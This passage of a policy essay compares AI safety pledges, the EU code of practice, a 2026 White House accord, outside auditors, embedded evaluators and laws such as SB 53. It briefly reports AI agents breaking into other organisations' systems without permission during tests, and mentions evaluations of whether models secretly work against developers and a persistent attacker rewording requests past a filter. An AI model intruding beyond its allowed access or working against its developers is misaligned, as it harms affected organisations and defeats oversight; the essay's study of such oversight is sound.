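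The 53% figure is the share of promised actions for which companies had published convincing evidence by the end of 2024. The share they carried out could be higher or lower. The study also cannot show how much companies would have done without the pledge. For instance, every company reported what its models could do, but companies also publish this information to sell their models.

A company may keep its promise and still fail to prevent harm. OpenAI scored full marks for red-teaming, yet in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The 2023 commitments covered testing models for hacking ability but included no rules for containing them during tests.

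A public comment period might have produced better commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as success, fit the kind of company that signs, and require public evidence. Researchers outside the companies could easily have made those points in June 2023, and adopting them would have made breaches much easier to notice. The companies might have refused to sign the stricter text, but then the public would have learned which clause they objected to.

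### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but it describes many of them in general terms. The code of practice explains in detail how a company can meet them. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, organised the drafting:

1. In July 2024 it invited companies, academics, civil society groups and other interested parties to take part. It also ran a public consultation, which drew about 430 replies.
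2. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers who scored the White House commitments.
3. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on September 30. They divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on how to assess, reduce and manage "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models.
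4. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. After each one, participants could send written comments and discuss the draft in their working groups.
5. Between drafts, the chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that provide the models.
6. The chairs delivered the final text on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. The Commission and the member states approved it on August 1, the day before the duties began to apply.

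The separate workshops caused the most resentment. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model providers had privileged access to the chairs while civil society groups struggled to be heard in crowded online meetings. If 1,000 people had split evenly among four working groups, a two-hour meeting would have given each person only 29 seconds to speak. Written comments had no length limit, but participants had only two weeks to comment on the November draft, and the next comment period ran over Christmas. Such deadlines are easier to meet for a large company that can assign a team than for a small charity that may have only one person available, who also has other duties.

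The Commission had a reasonable case for meeting providers separately, since they would have to follow the code and knew whether a proposed test was practical. But the meetings also let providers argue for weaker terms with no critics there to respond. The Commission could have kept most of the technical benefit by publishing detailed minutes or inviting a few independent specialists to every workshop.

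### What changed between the European drafts

Civil society groups were angriest about a change in how the drafts treated discrimination. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every developer of a highly capable model had to assess. In March 2025 the chairs moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process that month because it thought the draft did too little about threats to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act also protested.

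A legal argument for the change was that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, while much weaker systems can also discriminate. Under the compromise in the final code, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the code covers discrimination again, but with a weaker requirement.

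Companies complained that the code demanded too much. Early in 2025 a senior Google executive called it a step in the wrong direction, and Meta's head of global affairs called it unworkable. Compulsory testing by outsiders was one of their main objections. The final code kept that duty but added exceptions, for example when a company has searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Copyright holders thought the code demanded too little, and a coalition of their organisations called the final version a missed opportunity.

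By August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

### Did openness improve the code or dilute it?

Consultation probably both improved and diluted the commitments, though the dilution seems to owe more to the companies' bargaining power than to the number of people consulted. The most obvious improvement is precision. A company that signs the European code must report a serious incident to the AI Office within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it is a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten days if it involves a death. Under the White House accord, companies should ensure that issues are "promptly identified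 and resolved". Ten days might be too long, but a fixed deadline gives outsiders something specific to dispute and lets a regulator tell when it has passed.

Some of that precision would have been there without consultation, because the experts were writing for a regulator that needed terms it could apply. Consultation more clearly affected the clause on fundamental rights, which the chairs strengthened after public protests. The chairs had published every draft, so the protesters could see what had changed and object before the text was final. Anthropic's critics could not do this before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

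Several of the weaker clauses match what companies asked for. The companies had their own meetings with the chairs and could refuse to sign, which would have embarrassed the Commission. Civil society groups could only walk out, as Reporters Without Borders did, and the code went ahead without them. Although nobody can check this, the code would probably have been weaker if the chairs had consulted only the companies, because the chairs would have faced the same threat of refusal and heard fewer objections from civil society.

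The AI Act limited how much pressure a company could put on the code's drafters. Meta refused to sign the code but still had to obey the Act and find another way to show that it did. The Commission could therefore publish a code that Meta rejected, as long as enough other companies accepted it. If the code had been purely voluntary, refusing would have had almost no consequences for Meta, and the drafters would have had a stronger reason to make concessions.

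### Five days in September 2026

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped write an American code fourteen months after Meta refused to sign the European one. At the state dinner where the idea began, he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then worked on principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support for the draft. *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site 24h, relays reports that the dinner was on September 24, five days before the signing.

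Zuckerberg publicly confirmed that the companies wrote the text, telling journalists that the leaders had drafted a list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

Under the accord, every company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls:

1. **Technical controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, during training and use. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
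2. **An internal team.** Staff check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone involved in the other layers and make sure that the company deals with the problems they raise.

The design has merits. The second layer provides internal audit, which most developers' safety frameworks had lacked. The third adds an outside check to testing that companies have mostly done themselves. The language about hacking was also timely. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it followed disclosures by three of the signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. A year of consultation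 would have delayed that response.

The accord's supporters can also point out that Meta and xAI signed it. Meta had rejected the European code and xAI had accepted only part of it, so getting both to promise an outside auditor was an achievement. Zuckerberg called the accord a start. The text leaves open whether its steps will become law, but the signatories committed to them either way.

But the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", a test quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If they are meant to block only the crudest requests for help with a weapon, an honest auditor could report that they work. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies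 could pass very different audits. None of the accord's four layers includes publishing the results.

Board committees will also vary in how independent they are. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can in effect choose the directors who are supposed to oversee the company's controls. The committee may still do good work, but outsiders have less reason to rely on it than on one at a company where no single shareholder has control.

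According to Scribner and colleagues, Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". The accord contains almost nothing that would let them do so. It provides for meetings to develop standards, but not for inspections like those the nuclear operators' institute conducts.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected to the whole approach, both because voluntary pledges are too weak and because they leave companies to decide for the public. In a comment that Duball quotes, he argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of the companies' decisions.

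The accord is close to what its drafter already wanted, which is another reason for caution. In an August phone call with Trump, Zuckerberg opposed an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, according to the reports that 24h relayed. He also thinks each developer should set its own pace. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and standards. He may sincerely believe this works best, and the other five signatories accepted it. But a drafting group that included people who favoured an independent regulator would at least have had to discuss one.

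Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder both attended the lunch, Stan reported, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and the European code, so a general dislike of such texts is probably not why they did not sign this one.

The administration was even less open about an earlier agreement. In August 2026 it settled a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government up to 30 days to review a powerful model before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials did not plan to publish it. Her source said that only a handful of companies were in the room and that key terms were not clearly defined. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only the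 companies know what it contains. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models with the government's approval. The accord is better in that anyone can read it, but the unpublished framework may do more for safety because it gives people outside the company access to a model before release.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable when it was signed. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. On December 3, task force members met representatives of the six signatories (xAI's parent company, SpaceX, attended for xAI) and announced the first dates. The White House worded some of the promises more firmly than others.

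| Step | Deadline | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Companies "agreed" |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | Companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for their controls | January 31, 2027 | Companies "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Companies "will aim" to |
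| Have the technical controls working | None announced | No dated promise |

CNA reported most of these terms. Of the steps with dates, only the board review is stated as an aim rather than a commitment, so a company that misses that date could fairly say it never promised to meet it. All the steps are voluntary, including those the companies committed to.

The accord's technical controls, the part that would stop a model from breaking into someone's computers, have the weakest timetable. Companies have to announce only a "roadmap and timeline" for them by December 31, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A company could meet that deadline by publishing a plan to finish the controls in 2029.

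The order of the steps also limits what the first checks can achieve. The companies must hire an auditor a month before the minimum standards for the audit are due. The board committees must review compliance by the same day as the standards are due, before anyone has had time to see whether the standards work. This order may be sensible if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then be judging controls they helped design.

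The dates are still an improvement. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting added heft to a nonbinding accord. Before December 3, a company could always reply that it was working on hiring an auditor. From January 1, 2027, a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired one and who it is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

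The deadlines will be much less useful for judging the content of the standards. "Minimum internal standards" could mean a demanding set of tests or a short statement of intentions, and the White House did not say who sets the minimum. It named only officials and the six companies as participants in the meeting.

### Why these texts cannot isolate the effect of consultation

The European code had by far the broadest consultation and is also the most demanding of the four texts, but the consultation may not be what made it demanding. The code was also the only text backed by a law, which lets the Commission fine companies that break their duties. The law could explain why the terms are precise, why companies accepted terms they disliked, and even why nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, since the result would matter. If the White House had invited comments on a one-page pledge, it might have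 received far fewer serious ones.

The pledges also differ in who signed them. Canada's code attracted mostly smaller domestic companies, while the 2026 accord covers six of the world's richest technology companies. Wang and colleagues found gaps of more than 20 percentage points between groups of companies that had signed the same text, so the choice of signatories alone could explain a gap that large between two pledges.

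A company might also keep the same promise more carefully in 2027 than in 2024, regardless of who wrote it, because its leaders are more frightened. In July 2023 nobody had seen AI agents break into another company, and few developers had a safety framework. By September 2026 the companies had suffered several embarrassing incidents, and some of their own leaders were calling for a slower pace.

Researchers could remove one of these differences by following the same companies across several texts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the 2023 commitments, the European code and the 2026 accord, and each time they accepted some form of outside testing or checking. Researchers could score how fully the companies kept that promise under each text. The law and the date would still vary, so a better score under the European code might reflect the threat of a fine. If the scores hardly differed,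 that would be some evidence that neither the consultation nor the law had changed much.

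## Outside auditors and legal penalties for broken AI promises

The six signatories of the White House accord have until December 31, 2026, to hire an external auditor. An auditor can see things inside a company that readers of its safety framework cannot. But if the company controls the audit, a favourable report means little. Even an honest, critical report may change nothing if nobody has the power to act on it.

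### How an audit works and where it can fail

An audit of a safety commitment involves five steps, and any of them can go wrong:

1. Someone selects and pays the auditor. If the company does both, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.
2. The auditor compares the company's conduct with a standard. Almost any conduct can meet a vague standard, and a standard that the company wrote may be too easy.
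3. The company gives the auditor access to records, models and staff. An auditor who sees only what managers hand over may miss the breach.
4. The auditor reports to someone. If only managers read the report, they can bury it.
5. Someone responds to a bad finding. Without a penalty, a duty to fix the problem or at least some publicity, the company can carry on as before.

Facebook's privacy audits show that an outside audit can miss a serious problem. Under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. It hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively for the previous two years. Yet in December 2015 Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political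 consultancy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept stricter audits. The FTC can now reject Facebook's choice of assessor, and the assessor may no longer rely mainly on what managers say.

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who hires and pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Factories there used to choose their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants for two years. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the rest to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once,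 so it cannot show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered by itself. The plants also had a legal limit to meet and a regulator that could punish them.

Even a fully independent auditor only answers the question someone has asked. Suppose a company promises that its filter will stop 95% of the dangerous requests in a set of 1,000 test questions. The auditor runs the test, counts 950 refusals and correctly reports that the company kept its promise. But if every attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that someone who rewords a request 20 times will succeed at least once is

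1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The audit found nothing wrong because the promise concerned the test, and the test does little to measure what a persistent attacker could do. For the same reason, an audit against a company's own safety framework can show that the company follows the framework but not that the framework is strict enough.

To judge whether it is, an auditor needs a standard from outside the company. Financial auditors have one because companies do not write the accounting rules they must follow, but AI auditors mostly lack an equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in the federal rules that OpenAI proposed in June. The proposal was quite specific about preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, but much less specific about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would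 do the assessing, on which everything else depended.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit may come too late for a model that a company trains and releases within a few months. On September 12, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic, which he heads, would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Altman then promised the same for OpenAI.

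Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors work for the government, so a bank that dislikes their findings cannot replace them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement.

Disagreement over who would control publication soon made negotiations difficult. In September Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as October 5, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. The companies'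 worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because the facts an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks may be the ones a competitor most wants.

On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had started work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR has the highest level, which adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

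OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

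On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had promised.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Apollo at OpenAI |
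|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, continuing | Two researchers, three weeks | Six staff, four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Not disclosed | Anything OpenAI has not selected |
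| Publication | METR decides, subject to narrow redactions | Broad summary only | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Can evaluators reveal that something is missing? | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row is important because readers may mistake a partial report for a complete one if the company can cut a sentence and also forbid the evaluator to mention the cut. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the withheld information, so Anthropic has to weigh each redaction against the suspicion it will cause.

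A subtler restriction in Apollo's terms prevents it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But evidence of a broken promise often comes first from a worried employee, so this rule could delay the most important findings or keep them out of the report.

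Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but other staff may become more cautious either way. The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

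Nobody has settled who should pay. Anthropic is paying for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, but it has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a rule that would exclude Accenture. Avoiding company money would make evaluators more independent, but small non-profits may struggle to raise enough to keep staff inside several companies for years.

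The arrangements also leave the fifth step of an audit mostly undefined. Evaluators can publish a bad finding, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not publicly agreed to stop training or delay a release because of one. Publicity may be enough when customers and governments are paying attention, as they were in the autumn of 2026, but it is much less dependable when they are paying less attention.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

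An American company can break a voluntary code without breaking any law, but it may get into legal trouble if it falsely tells the public that it follows the code. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC must show that a company's statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

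The FTC used this power against Google in 2012. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the browser's default settings would block its tracking cookies, and had then bypassed those settings. It had also claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association whose members promised to disclose how they collected data. The FTC argued that this claim was false too. Google paid a penalty of $22.5 million without admitting that it had broken the law.

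The FTC could seek that penalty because an order from an earlier case already barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices. A company facing its first deception case usually risks less. The FTC can order it to stop, often through a settlement that lasts 20 years, and then seek penalties if the company violates the order. A company's first promise therefore has rather weak legal backing, although any company would dislike a long order with compulsory audits.

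It was fairly easy to compare Google's statements with what its software did, but AI companies' promises are often much harder to prove false. A company that writes that it "may consider" pausing development has told the truth whether it pauses or not. A promise about the future does not become deceptive merely because the company later changes its mind, so the FTC would need evidence that the company misdescribed its existing practices or never meant to keep its promise. The FTC would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help may never have thought about the company's tests for biological weapons, and the people such a weapon would hurt may not be customers.

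Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that says nothing about pausing cannot mislead anyone about it. Lawyers worried about liability will prefer to write that a company "may" act rather than that it "will". Enforcing existing promises more strictly could therefore make companies more honest but also make their codes less useful.

In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to an Axios source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, it requested documents about security incidents and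 safeguards, some marketing materials, and content about privacy policies, and planned to seek testimony from top executives.

The request for marketing materials would fit an inquiry into false safety claims, but also several other inquiries. The FTC has not announced that it is comparing the companies' conduct with their safety frameworks. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that when the agency confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found violations or what might follow. Engadget reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House AI task force, which set the accord's first deadlines with some of the companies his agency is investigating. The FTC is not the only possible enforcer, since eight state attorneys general have separately sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

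### Laws that give a framework force

A law can avoid some of the problems with deception cases by requiring a company to have and follow a safety framework. California did this in SB 53, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's AI Act instead puts the main safety duties in the law itself.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
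|---|---|---|---|
| Published | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A summary of training data; most safety documents go only to regulators |
| Followed | The company's own framework | The company's own framework | Duties to test the most capable models, reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
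| Audited | No compulsory outside audit | No compulsory outside audit | No regular audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
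| Outsiders' say over content | None over a company's text | None over a company's text, though a state office can make further rules | Stakeholders commented on the code of practice |

The two American laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models. Under SB 53, such a company must have a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside assessors. It must update the framework at least once a year and publish its reasons within 30 days of any important change. It must also report most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours.

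SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework. California's attorney general can therefore act on a broken promise without showing that it affected anyone's choice of chatbot, although the company still writes the promise. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* contrasts such transparency laws with laws that would require a state licence or a way to shut a model down. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement.

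A company can also decide which of its promises the law will enforce. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi pointed out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in the one it has no legal duty to follow, though the separation may simply have been good drafting, since a statute requires particular information in a particular form. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may also cover some false claims in the voluntary document.

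The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the main duties apply. If keeping a promise meant delaying a model and losing $100 million in sales, a purely self-interested company would pay the penalty even if it were sure to be caught. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit could do more harm than the fine. The EU can impose much larger fines, up to €300 million for a company with €10 billion in yearly revenue.

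The duties the EU imposes on companies can still be uncertain in practice. For example, companies can disagree about which incidents they must report to the AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident that OpenAI did not report, involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. It suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A large fine deters a company less when it can plausibly argue that the duty did not apply.

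In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence if they were sued for harm their models had caused. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would publish their details and take reports of misconduct.

Enrolling auditors makes it easier to find out who they are and whether anyone has complained about them, but it does not make the company's standard stricter. Certification could apply an outside standard, though the defence would give developers a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. Anyone relying on SB 813, AB 1405 or Illinois' SB 315 should check the final text for start dates, penalties, and whether it requires an audit or gives outsiders a say, since lawmakers can change these points late, as they did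 with SB 53.

### Amodei's case for a legal mandate and Sacks's objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei called for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The law would also allow a model's training or use to be blocked under some conditions.

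Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Even if five companies contain their models carefully, a sixth that does not can still cause a disaster. Voluntary promises also slow down careful companies, which a careless competitor can exploit. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

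The actions of Amodei's own company illustrate the second problem. He wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. One explanation is that 14 days is the longest it can wait without falling behind competitors. A less generous one is that the company is more willing to recommend a long wait than to try one.

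Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that passed a lenient audit could therefore still be sued for carelessness, which would avoid the weakness of the defence in the early version of SB 813.

David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, objected the same day. The law's duties might begin with models trained using 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ he said leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Smaller developers would then have to pay for compliance, giving better-funded competitors an advantage. In October he had made a similar complaint about a bill drafted by Anthropic, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. But he accepted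 that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported.

The economics behind his objection is sound. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, it takes 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 50% from one that earns $10 million. Stigler would have expected large companies to welcome such a rule. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, calling its support for regulation a "regulatory capture strategy", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could benefit everyone.

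Whether the objection applies to Anthropic's proposals depends on the other thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the policy framework behind the bill covered only developers that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. A startup that trained a model above 10²⁵ operations would be exempt unless it also met one of these financial thresholds. Sacks's objection would be much weaker if the final law kept this financial condition but strong if it dropped it, especially since cheaper computing will bring more developers over a fixed compute threshold each year.

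Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ also has a drawback. Computing power measures the effort that went into training a model, and a developer with better methods or more dangerous data could build a harmful model with less. A law could give small developers cheaper duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and reserve audits for large ones. That would answer much of the complaint about costs while keeping some oversight of small developers' models.

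The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic wanted a weak law to protect itself. Its draft would have required regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have to report certain imminent dangers to the government within 72 hours. But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

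Anthropic shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices, and the public learned of it after someone leaked a version to the press. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino defended the draft as an early translation of the company's ideas into legal language but accepted that parts of it could improve. In a concession to critics within days of their seeing the text, he said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators.

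## Whether a shared standards body could do for AI what professional bodies do

Congress may take years to pass a law like the one Anthropic drafted, if it passes one at all. In the summer of 2026 some developers proposed a shared body that would set safety standards for all of them, somewhat as a professional regulator does for its members. The table compares one such regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), with the safety framework that each AI developer now writes for itself.

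| | General Medical Council | A single AI developer's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | Every licensed doctor in the UK | The company that wrote them |
| Whether one can opt out | Only by giving up medical practice in the UK | Yes, by rewriting the framework, although some laws require a company to have one |
| Who drafts | GMC staff, with outside advisers | Company staff |
| Whom the drafters consult | Anyone who comments on the published draft | Whomever the company chooses; Anthropic must also consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
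| Who can amend | The GMC, though its procedural rules also need the Privy Council's approval | The company's leaders |
| Who investigates | GMC staff, then a tribunal with at least one lay member | Company staff and, at some companies, outside evaluators |
| Heaviest sanction | Loss of the right to practise | None in the framework itself; fines under some state and European laws |
| Who supervises | The Professional Standards Authority and the courts | The company's board |

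A shared standards body could write one set of rules for every developer, consult outsiders about the rules and investigate breaches, but punishing them would be much harder.

### Few companies and no common licence

A doctor who loses her licence in the UK cannot practise there. AI developers in the United States don't need a licence to train or sell a model, so a company expelled from a shared standards body could keep doing both.

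A licence for AI companies would also be hard to revoke. Only a few companies build frontier models, and many businesses depend on them, so closing one down would hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. A company that knows this may not take the threat of losing its licence seriously. Licensing each model separately would probably work better, because refusing to approve a new model before release leaves the older ones running, and nobody depends on the new one yet.

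Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, sees the direct competition between AI developers as an advantage for enforcement. Any given rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one of them will want the body to enforce it against its rivals. This seems right when the burdens differ widely, but it is less convincing when they are about the same, as with a waiting period before release, because the companies could all gain by quietly letting the rule lapse.

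Thomas would adopt part of the professional model by licensing individuals. Each developer would name safety officers, who might need a licence from the shared body to sign off on a model's evaluation. The officers would also sit on a committee that could take concerns directly to the body's board. At present, an employee who refuses to approve a dangerous model risks her job. A licence would give her a reason to resist pressure from her employer, because if she approved the model improperly she could lose the licence and, with it, her chance of doing the same work elsewhere. But there are few employers, so she might still struggle to find another job after refusing.

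### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

Most proposals for AI copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, which regulates competing firms as well as individuals. Congress first let securities dealers' associations regulate their members in 1938. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers.

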